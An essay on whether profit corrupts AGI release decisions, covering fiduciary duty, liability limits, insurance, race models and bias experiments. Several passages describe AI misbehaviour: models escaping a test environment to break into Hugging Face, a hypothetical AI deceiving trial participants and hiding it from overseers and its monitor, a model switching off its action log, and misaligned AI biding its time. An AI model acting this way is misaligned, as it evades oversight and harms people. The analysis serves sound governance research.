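# The profit motive in decisions about AGI, and whether a company's ruin is a smaller disaster than society's

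## The dispute, the companies and the terms

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and each has to decide whether each of its models is safe enough to release. Some people argue that nobody who stands to profit from such a decision should make it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both built versions of this idea into their company structures. The dispute is over whether that can work and what happens if the attempt ruins the company.

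Suppose a company's board must decide whether to release a model now, which would bring in several billion dollars over the next year. The company's testers have found that the model sometimes gets around the limits they set for it. They do not know why, and they want two more months. A competitor will probably be selling something similar by then. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described much the same choice, including the extra couple of months, in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The question has already come up at OpenAI. Zico Kolter, who chairs a safety committee there, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees.

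The money from a release goes to shareholders, including any staff who own shares, and customers get a useful product. If the model turns out to be dangerous, much of the harm falls on other people. Economists call a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction an externality; pollution is the usual example. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that had no part in the test. Externalities can also be good. A medicine that researchers found with the model's help would benefit people who never paid for the model, so outsiders also lose out if the release is delayed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that NPR quoted that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits".

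### What the companies are building, and what it is worth

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The most cited definition comes from OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People can disagree about when a system meets this definition, and money has depended on the answer. In early 2025, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest backer, gave Microsoft no right to AGI technologies.

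Misaligned AI is AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend and would not endorse. In the standard example, the owners of a very capable system tell it to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts everything within reach into paperclips. Misuse is a different danger, in which a person wants something bad and the AI does it. OpenAI has warned on its website that a "misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world".

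Equity means ownership shares, whose value rises and falls with the profit that investors expect. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion in a separate private sale, and became one of the few listed companies worth more than $1 trillion. NPR put the stake of each of its seven co-founders at more than $20 billion and the combined holdings of its 5,300 employees at about $232 billion. Holding a model back for two months can therefore affect employees' own savings. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if it is not developed responsibly. OpenAI has not yet gone public, but the nonprofit that oversees it owns a stake worth close to $200 billion.

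### Whom a board serves

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for someone else's interests or for a stated purpose. All company directors have one, but whom or what they must serve varies, and so does who can sue them if they fail. The table summarizes the law in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated. It draws on *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

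| Type of organisation | What directors must serve | Who can usually sue them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | The shareholders | Shareholders |
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | A balance between shareholders' money, the interests of people whom the company's conduct affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter | Shareholders |
| Nonprofit | The purpose of the charity (it has no shareholders) | Other directors and the state attorney general |

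An ordinary board is free to wait the two months. Courts do not second-guess a business decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest, which in practice protects directors who give some weight to outsiders' interests. Some scholars therefore regard the public benefit corporation (PBC) as almost redundant. But shareholders elect an ordinary board, and they can replace it with one that will not wait.

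A nonprofit board has no shareholders. *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter of April 2025, describes the duty of OpenAI's nonprofit directors as making AGI safe and beneficial for everyone, "even if it means no profits are ever made". It points out that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have to consider shareholders' money, and that only shareholders can sue to shift the balance, which they have every reason to shift toward returns. In Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), an interviewer asked Rose Chan Loui, who directs a UCLA centre on nonprofits, what a PBC's public purpose amounts to, and she answered, "It's good PR." She was not much more confident about penalties for nonprofit directors, because although an attorney general can remove them, insurance would probably cover most of what they might have to pay.

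OpenAI is now somewhere between the two forms. Its business became a PBC in October 2025, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions before allowing the change. The PBC's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Kolter's committee, which belongs to the nonprofit, can halt a release.

### When a decision is corrupted

People who say that profit corrupts decisions about AGI usually mean that it creates a conflict of interest, not that anyone is taking bribes. Writing about medicine in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) distinguished primary from secondary interests. The primary interest is the purpose of the role, which for a doctor is the patient's health. A secondary interest is something else the doctor may want, such as money, promotion or a favour for a friend. A conflict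 of interest exists when circumstances create a real risk that a secondary interest will have too much influence on judgments about the primary one.

Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, called most secondary interests, such as money, legitimate within limits and objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship. A conflict of interest describes a person's situation. It does not imply a bad motive, and it exists even if the person decides impeccably. Investigating motives case by case would be intrusive, Thompson argued, and outsiders could almost never establish them, since the people who decide are not always aware of their own motives. Judging decisions by their results does not solve the problem either, because the judgment may be possible only after the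 damage is done.

Sometimes the secondary interest does sway a decision. A decision is corrupted when money, or some other interest that should not count, has swayed it, even if nobody was dishonest. For example, a director who sincerely believes that the model is safe, but believes it partly because of the shares, has made a corrupted decision.

Conflicts also come in degrees. In Thompson's scheme, undue influence is more likely when the gain is large relative to normal income, the tie to the company is long and close, and the person has more freedom to decide. The conflict is more serious when the decision affects more people, and less serious when independent reviewers can check it. A founder with $20 billion in shares who helps decide on a release would rank high on most of these counts. Thompson also allowed that a conflict is sometimes worth accepting, because the scientist who discovered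 a treatment may be the only person able to design a sound trial of it. An AI company could say the same of the researchers who built a model.

His remedies range from disclosure to barring the person from the decision, with measures such as selling the shares or setting up an independent overseer in between. The remedy at issue in the AGI debate is insulation, which means any arrangement that gives decisions to people who don't gain from profit and don't answer to anyone who does.

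Medicine is an imperfect guide in one respect, because most people agree on what a doctor is for. The director of an ordinary company has a legal duty to shareholders, so profit is close to being the primary interest of that role, and a director who puts it first is arguably just doing the job. Anyone who calls such a decision corrupted must believe that decisions about AGI should serve the public whatever the company's legal form, a view OpenAI's founders held.

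### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Its aim was to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. The founders did not know when human-level AI would come within reach, but they thought the world would then need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interests. Donors including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services committed $1 billion, but Not for Private Gain reports that OpenAI raised $130.5 million from donors as a nonprofit.

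Much of the worry was about Google, which had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI company. In a 2015 message that the open letter reproduces, Sam Altman, one of the founders, wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world and that its staff receive "startup-like compensation" if it worked. Personal reward was therefore part of the plan before the organisation existed. Chan Loui told Chicago Booth Review that nonprofit status was also a way to recruit. As she heard the story, co-founder Greg Brockman offered ten researchers far less than Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted.

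In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." It expected to need substantial resources, and it promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. Humanity cannot sue to enforce such a duty. In law, the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's charitable purpose, and the attorneys general were responsible for enforcing it for the public.

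OpenAI also wrote that it feared the last stage of AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. An ordinary board would struggle to explain this promise to shareholders, because it means giving up the product around the time it becomes most valuable.

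After OpenAI began taking money from investors in 2019, it capped their returns. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that the company did not want an incentive to chase unlimited value and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". Critics make the same argument about profit. OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring. The promise to stop and assist may have survived, because the agreements with the attorneys general require the PBC to adopt the Charter, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to confirm that it stands by the promise.

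### The comparison argument

A board that puts its mission first may have to risk the company. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, by then the chief executive, and the staff revolted. A lawyer for OpenAI warned the directors that the company could collapse. Helen Toner, one of them, replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." In a Wall Street Journal interview, reprinted by Kanebridge News as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, she explained that she had meant AGI could go well for humanity without OpenAI. She added that the directors had all worked hard to keep the company going.

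Her reply rests on the comparison argument, the claim that the ruin or misgovernment of one company is a smaller harm than a disaster for society. People use this argument for two different purposes.

One position is that an insulated board should be willing to ruin its company. Such a board exists to keep profit from settling the most dangerous decisions. If the directors back down when threatened with ruin, anyone able to ruin the company, such as a large investor or the staff acting together, can overrule them, and profit will settle those decisions after all. Losing the company would hurt investors, employees and customers, but that harm has a limit, and the harm from an AGI disaster might not. Ann Skeet, in *OpenAI’s Board Might Have Been Dysfunctional–but They Made the Right Choice*, defended OpenAI's directors on the narrower ground that a nonprofit board has a special duty to its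 mission. She also acknowledged that OpenAI could neither do research nor deploy anything if most of its staff left.

The other, older purpose is to argue that misgovernment at one company matters little beside the problem of misaligned AI. Six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander replied to its founders in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). The founders proposed to share powerful AI widely because they feared that a single company would control it, while Alexander feared that nobody would. A careful developer has to spend years on testing that a careless one skips, and open publication gives the careful developer's work to the careless one. Alexander considered the outcomes that the founders might be trying to prevent and concluded that the most extreme, Google taking over the world, "doesn't even weigh on the same scale" as the likely destruction of the human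 race.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Aligned to whom?* they say the question of whose values an AI should follow is moot for now, because nobody can put any particular goals into one. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* they write that if OpenAI shut down, some other company or nation "would destroy the world in its stead".

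Both sides judge a company's ruin to be a smaller disaster than society's, but their practical advice is nearly opposite. The board's defenders think that who makes the decisions at a single company matters enough to justify losing it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect little from a change at any one company while the others carry on. The journalist Bethany McLean, interviewing Chan Loui for Chicago Booth Review, used a similar point against Toner's remark. She argued that if OpenAI disappeared, AGI would still come, and the loss of the company "would be a blip".

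## Why profit and public safety come apart

A company can estimate a model's dangers accurately, weigh them without bias and still release it when the public would be better off waiting. This can happen because the company counts only the harm it will have to pay for, and it cannot pay more than it owns, or because rivals may win the market while it waits.

### Harm that no company could pay for

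Companies have a reason to be careful because courts make them pay for much of the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined what happens when a company owes more than it can pay, which lawyers call being judgment proof. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Any accident that causes more than $100 million in losses costs the utility the same $100 million. The utility may therefore build a plant whose risks outweigh its benefits, and then spend too little on running it safely.

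If a company with assets A has a chance p of causing harm of size L, society's expected loss is p × L. The company's expected loss is p × min(L, A), where min(L, A) is the smaller of L and A. The two losses are equal as long as the company could pay in full. Once L exceeds A, further harm increases society's expected loss but not the company's.

Precautions also cost money. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) models a person with assets A who spends x on care and has a probability p(x) of causing a loss L. The person chooses the x that minimises x + p(x) × min(L, A), since they can't pay more than they own. The best x for society minimises x + p(x) × L, and it is always higher than the person's choice if they could not pay for the loss in full.

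Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. A precaution costing $5 billion would halve that chance.

| | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it | What the precaution saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $100 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Company with $100 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
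| Company with $1 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

The precaution costs a tenth of what it is worth to society but ten times what it is worth to the company, so the company skips it. A company with ten times the assets would only break even on it.

The same problem affects the decision whether to release at all. If the release earns the company $20 billion, the company expects to end up $19 billion ahead. Society comes out ahead only if customers and everyone else gain at least another $80 billion. They might, but the company would release the system even if they didn't.

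The legal rule makes some difference. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from someone's dynamite. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Shavell found that negligence gives the stronger incentive to take care, because a company that takes enough care escapes liability. In the worked example, any sensible court would call the $5 billion precaution reasonable. The company still skips it, because it would spend $5 billion to avoid an expected bill of $1 billion. A company would take the precaution under negligence if it had more than $500 billion, but under strict liability only if it had more than $1 trillion.

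How close real companies are to this position depends on the size of the accident. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for an AI insurer, considered whether frontier AI companies could pay a $20 billion bill. Trout thought that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could pay easily, that small startups would probably go bankrupt, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on more money from investors. Anthropic has since raised more than $100 billion, so a $20 billion bill is now less of a worry, but a harm of $10 trillion is still several times what the company is worth.

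Market value is also a poor guide to what victims would get, because it consists largely of expected future profits, which a catastrophe would wipe out. Those profits still affect the owners' incentives, because the owners would lose them. A is therefore better read as everything the owners stand to lose, even if much less would be left for victims. Trout criticises the judgment-proof model for leaving out future profits and anything people value besides money, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. If that is right, liability may be a weak restraint on such people even when their companies could pay.

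A large enough AI disaster could also kill the people who run the company. They presumably count their own deaths as a loss, but those deaths are a very small part of L.

### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation. He therefore wants courts to charge companies for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it, because a company that could not pay for a catastrophe can still pay a smaller amount.

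Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them. It hides this from its human overseers and from the AI that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in all. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which, divided among the hundred participants, means each could collect a further $20 million in punitive damages.

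In the earlier example, the release has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. After a near miss, the court could therefore award $100 billion, which is everything the company owns, or $50 billion if the company had taken the precaution. Suppose the company expects a near miss after one in four such releases. The precaution then saves it about $13 billion on average instead of $0.5 billion, so it pays the $5 billion the precaution costs. A near miss after one release in eleven would be enough. Weil's proposal can change the decision even though the company could never pay for the catastrophe.

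However, the result depends heavily on the jury's estimate. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% instead of 1%, nine in ten releases would have to be followed by near misses before the precaution paid for itself. Weil accepts that such estimates are very hard to make, but argues that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on one, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. He also acknowledges that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and that courts dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. In his example, the ratio is 200 to 1. State courts or legislatures could change these rules.

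A harder problem is that a misaligned AI might behave well until it could do great damage, leaving no earlier near miss for a court to act on. Companies might also fix the small failures that lead to lawsuits without reducing the large risk. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agreed that this could happen. He wants damages to depend on how closely the small harm and the catastrophic risk are correlated, so that a company gains little by preventing the small harm alone.

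The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests how hard these cases would be. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that it did minimal economic damage, but that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under Weil's scheme, OpenAI would pay only for the chance that its agents could have caused a catastrophe in July. The award might be small, because Amodei's warning is about later, more capable agents.

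In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes reducing developers' liability instead. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care, and certification would protect them from lawsuits over misuse by their customers. Unlike damages, a good safety standard works even on a company that could never pay. Shavell made the same point about safety regulation in general, but added that the regulator has to know what to require. Weil thinks nobody knows that yet for very capable AI. In his view, the threat of paying damages gives companies a reason to find out, whereas rules and negligence law mostly enforce what is already standard practice.

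### Insurance

Companies that might not be able to pay for the harm they cause tend to buy too little insurance. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. If this person bought full cover, 70% of the premium would go toward losses they would never have borne themselves. Many proposals therefore make insurance compulsory, and Weil would require more of it as a model's dangerous capabilities grow.

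Compulsory insurance makes the company pay for the risk before anything goes wrong. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected bill is $1,000, but $500,000 of cover costs a premium of $5,000. Someone who would gain less than $5,000 from the activity gives it up. Those who continue have a reason to be more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions, because it charges careful customers less. If it can't, insurance makes people less careful, since someone else will pay.

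Insurers are struggling to judge AI risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of their exposure comes from existing policies that do not mention AI, and that they have not priced it. Some have begun to exclude AI risks. Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so those claims soon become outdated. The report, written largely by people in insurance, recommends testing the systems directly and using the results to set premiums.

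The limited amount of cover available is the bigger obstacle. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. In the worked example, that much cover at a fair price costs $200 million, and the precaution would halve the premium. This would raise the company's saving from the precaution from $0.5 billion to $0.6 billion, still far less than the $5 billion the precaution costs. The insurer's loss is capped too, so it loses the same $20 billion whether the harm is $20 billion or $10 trillion.

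An insurer may still provide a useful second opinion. Under Weil's plan, a developer could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up the money instead. Measures that prevent a $20 billion accident may also prevent a much larger one. Trout relies on this overlap, and thinks the best arrangement would be a mutual, an insurer owned by the AI companies it covers. Each member would lose money if another had an accident, so members would have a reason to check on one another.

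Trout and colleagues use nuclear power as a model for covering the largest losses. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, while nobody can yet do this for arbitrarily capable AI, so relieving companies of the worst losses would weaken their incentive to prevent them. The $10 trillion in the worked example supports his objection, since $13 billion is only about 0.1% of it. A government guarantee would help victims, but on its own it would barely change the company's calculation.

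The government could, however, charge for the guarantee. Trout suggests risk-based premiums even for disasters that no insurer would cover, including extinction. In that case nobody would be left to compensate, and the premium would really be a tax. In the example, the fair premium is $100 billion, or $50 billion with the precaution. A company would take the precaution or, more likely, not release the model. In principle this closes the whole gap without waiting for a near miss. But the government has to know p and L, and if it estimates either at a tenth of its true value, the premium will be a tenth of what it should be.

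### Competition

The companies in Shavell's model have no rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI, which it assumes would be extremely powerful. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus s, finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

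Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that cares only about money, and earns none unless it wins, has an e of about 1. An organisation that kept OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival and help it would have an e close to 0. Money is only one source of enmity, and two governments that feared each other could also have an e of 1.

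Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level s slightly, it becomes a little more likely to win, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it also becomes slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it does win. With n teams, these two effects balance when s = μ/(e × n), where μ measures how widely capability varies between teams. If μ/(e × n) is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. When μ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, so a team gains little by lowering its safety.

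The table shows the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when μ = 1. In this case, dropping all precautions gains a team as much as the largest possible difference in capability.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
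| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts. The danger increases with more teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take these risks and a weak team seldom beats many others.

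The teams in this model choose once and never see what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the most capable model is ahead of it, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, the only equilibrium of the simple kind the paper focuses on is pacing, in which the leader pauses while safety research catches up. At intermediate risk, either can happen. Companies that care only about profit may therefore slow down without a regulator, to protect their own business.

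In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies ignore everyone else's losses from a disaster. In the simplest version, the two companies earn more by racing forever than by pacing forever if the rate of disaster is lower than the extra growth in profits that racing brings. If racing makes profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster, they would rather race than pace even at a disaster rate of 19% a year, however many other people the disaster would hurt. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies counted any of those people's losses.

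They also reach a different conclusion about information. When companies can hide their most capable models for a while, pacing is harder to sustain because one company can build a large lead before its rival reacts. In the 2013 model nobody can react, so knowledge of a rival only adds pressure. Real AI companies do respond to each other's releases, so the newer result is the better guide on this point.

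Other models give less hopeful results. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. A player that expects to suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it has little reason to let the other go first. Much therefore depends on whether a company that slows down can expect its rival to do the same.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some experimental evidence. Participants were paired and chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The finding that falling behind drives unsafe development fits the 2013 prediction that weak teams gamble, although people in an experiment are in a very different position from a company's board.

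Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the effect of competition from that of the externality, which is that each company bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. In the model, three companies compete for a commercial prize. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. Gan removed competition and the externality in both possible orders and averaged the results. On that average, competition explains 65% of the difference in risk and the externality explains the rest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, competition explains 44%.

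The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that companies would spend half their computing power on research. The split between the two causes is only as reliable as these assumptions. Gan's companies, like Fudenberg and Koh's, consider only what they themselves would lose, so even the common rule leaves out harm to the public and benefits to customers.

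Gan also found that restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. This limits what insulating a board from profit can do, since the board can slow its own company but its rivals still have an interest in profit.

One of Gan's results conflicts with Scott Alexander's argument that open publication helps careless developers. If every company published its findings immediately, no company could get ahead, and each would bear all of the danger its research added, since its own models would advance too. The companies would therefore slow to the coordinated pace. Gan admits that real publication is slower and less complete, and that foreign rivals would also read the findings. Gan's model also assumes that every company weighs the danger correctly, which Alexander's careless developer fails to do.

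### Customers, reputation and the race to the top

Customers can punish a company faster than a court can. A business that uses an AI agent to manage its accounts will drop it if it invents figures. Trout argues that AI companies therefore have good commercial reasons to prevent frequent, visible failures, and that safety work is often hard to distinguish from quality work. For such failures, losing customers may cost a company more than any lawsuit, and its interests may be close to the public's.

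Rare catastrophes are different because a customer cannot easily tell whether a model has a 1% or a 0.5% chance of causing one. A company that spends $5 billion on that reduction may see no visible benefit. Trout adds that startups under pressure to grow worry more about falling behind than about an unlikely disaster. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. When the examples in the question included more everyday problems, such as biased decisions, fewer researchers said the priority should be "much more" than it is now. He takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The survey measures only researchers' opinions, but the result is what we would expect if his argument is right.

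The amount a company can lose through its reputation also has an upper limit. A company that loses every customer has lost everything its owners had in it, and A already includes that. If the harm is greater than A, the threat of losing customers cannot make the company take the excess into account. Some of the reputational damage also falls on competitors. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant hurt the whole American nuclear industry, and Trout expects a comparable AI accident to hurt the whole AI industry. A careful company would suffer for a careless one's mistake, so each has less reason to protect the reputation they share.

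The most optimistic reply is that companies can compete on safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says it has been Anthropic's strategy since the beginning. By building carefully and succeeding commercially, the company tries "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". If customers prefer the safer product, rivals have to improve theirs or lose business. In the terms of the 2013 model, precautions would then raise a team's score, and the trade-off that drives the race would disappear.

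This is partly plausible. Anthropic's flotation shows that investors will put a very high value on a company that warns them about catastrophic risk, although it does not show that customers chose Anthropic for its caution. Trout and colleagues report that successive models have done better on published tests of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, as one would expect if safety sells. But they also report that reliability has improved more slowly than capability, and that the worst incidents have become more serious, from chatbots inventing refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

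The strategy works best on dangers that customers notice. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that safe AI may be somewhat profitable if the market demands it, but argues that competition can still make caution look too expensive. He proposes that companies test each other's models and share what they learn about safety. They may hesitate because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to pause development could look like one to restrict output.

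Competing on safety would not necessarily slow companies down. In Gan's model, requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while a common rule on speed reduces it to 4.1%. Amodei writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He still wants a race to the top, but he no longer thinks investing in risk prevention is enough and now proposes that the whole industry slow down.

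## How financial interest changes judgment

The company in the worked example knew that its release had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. Real companies have to estimate that chance, and the people who make the estimate often gain from a low one. At 1%, the $5 billion precaution was only just worth its cost to a company with $1 trillion. If the staff sincerely estimate the chance of disaster at 0.5%, the precaution seems to save the company only $2.5 billion, so the company skips it. The threat of liability does not correct the mistake, because the company uses the same estimate to weigh that threat.

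### An ambiguous test before a launch

Suppose five days before a launch, a company's testers run a new model 200 times in a simulated office. In three runs, the model switches off the log that records its actions. The model may be avoiding supervision, or a fault in the simulation may make the log look like a broken program. The head of the testing team owns shares in the company and sincerely wants to know which explanation is right.

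The shares can affect what evidence the team leader looks for. The leader would have accepted a clean result without question, but responds to this one by asking an engineer to check the simulation for faults. Most simulations have some, and the engineer finds one. Nobody checks whether a fault also hid the behaviour in some of the other 197 runs.

Financial interests can also affect how the leader reads ambiguous evidence. The fault explains two of the three cases. In the third, the model's notes mention that the log was slowing it down. Someone who hopes to launch on time may read this as a harmless remark about efficiency, while someone with nothing to gain may read it as a motive.

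Finally, financial interest can affect when the inquiry stops. The team repairs the simulation and runs 50 more trials. The log stays on in all of them, and the launch goes ahead. But if the model switches off the log in 1.5% of runs, 50 runs have a 47% chance of missing it. If the log had gone off again, the team would probably have looked for another fault and run another batch. At that rate, a team that allows itself up to three batches has an 85% chance of getting one in which the log stays on throughout.

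People stop investigating when they get a good result and keep investigating when they get a bad one. This creates a bias even though nobody has lied and each step is ordinary engineering.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes how financial interest can change judgment without anyone noticing. People who have argued for a position remember the arguments for it more easily, and they tend to adjust their beliefs to match what they have already said. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of negotiation experiments, likewise traces self-serving judgments to people evaluating information selectively.

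### Mock lawsuits and audits

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Half played the plaintiff, who wanted $100,000, and half played the defendant. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If a pair failed to settle, the plaintiff would receive what a judge had awarded after reading the same file. The outcome counted toward the students' grades.

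Before bargaining, the students guessed the judge's award and could earn a reward for accuracy. Among pairs who received no further help, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average. The actual award was $30,560. About 35% of these pairs failed to settle.

The researchers asked the remaining pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. The gap fell to $4,676, and only 4% failed to settle. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

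People can become biased without any financial stake. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to argue one side of an insider-trading case or to act as the judge. More than half of those who argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those who argued against it. The bias appeared within 40 minutes. Reminding students to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

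Financial interest can also bias professionals. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult accounting problems. Half of the auditors imagined that the company under review had hired them, and the other half imagined that an outside investor had. Those in the first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for the second. The two groups' own valuations did not differ significantly. The effect was modest, but these auditors had reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a criminal conviction, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

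In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether larger financial stakes produced more bias. Participants played the buyer or seller of a company, or an adviser to one of them. Some advisers received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped the client would reward them afterwards. Each adviser also gave a valuation that the client never saw, and earned $3 if it was close to the valuation of independent experts.

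The experts valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' advisers privately valued it at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure. How the researchers paid the advisers did not significantly affect these private valuations.

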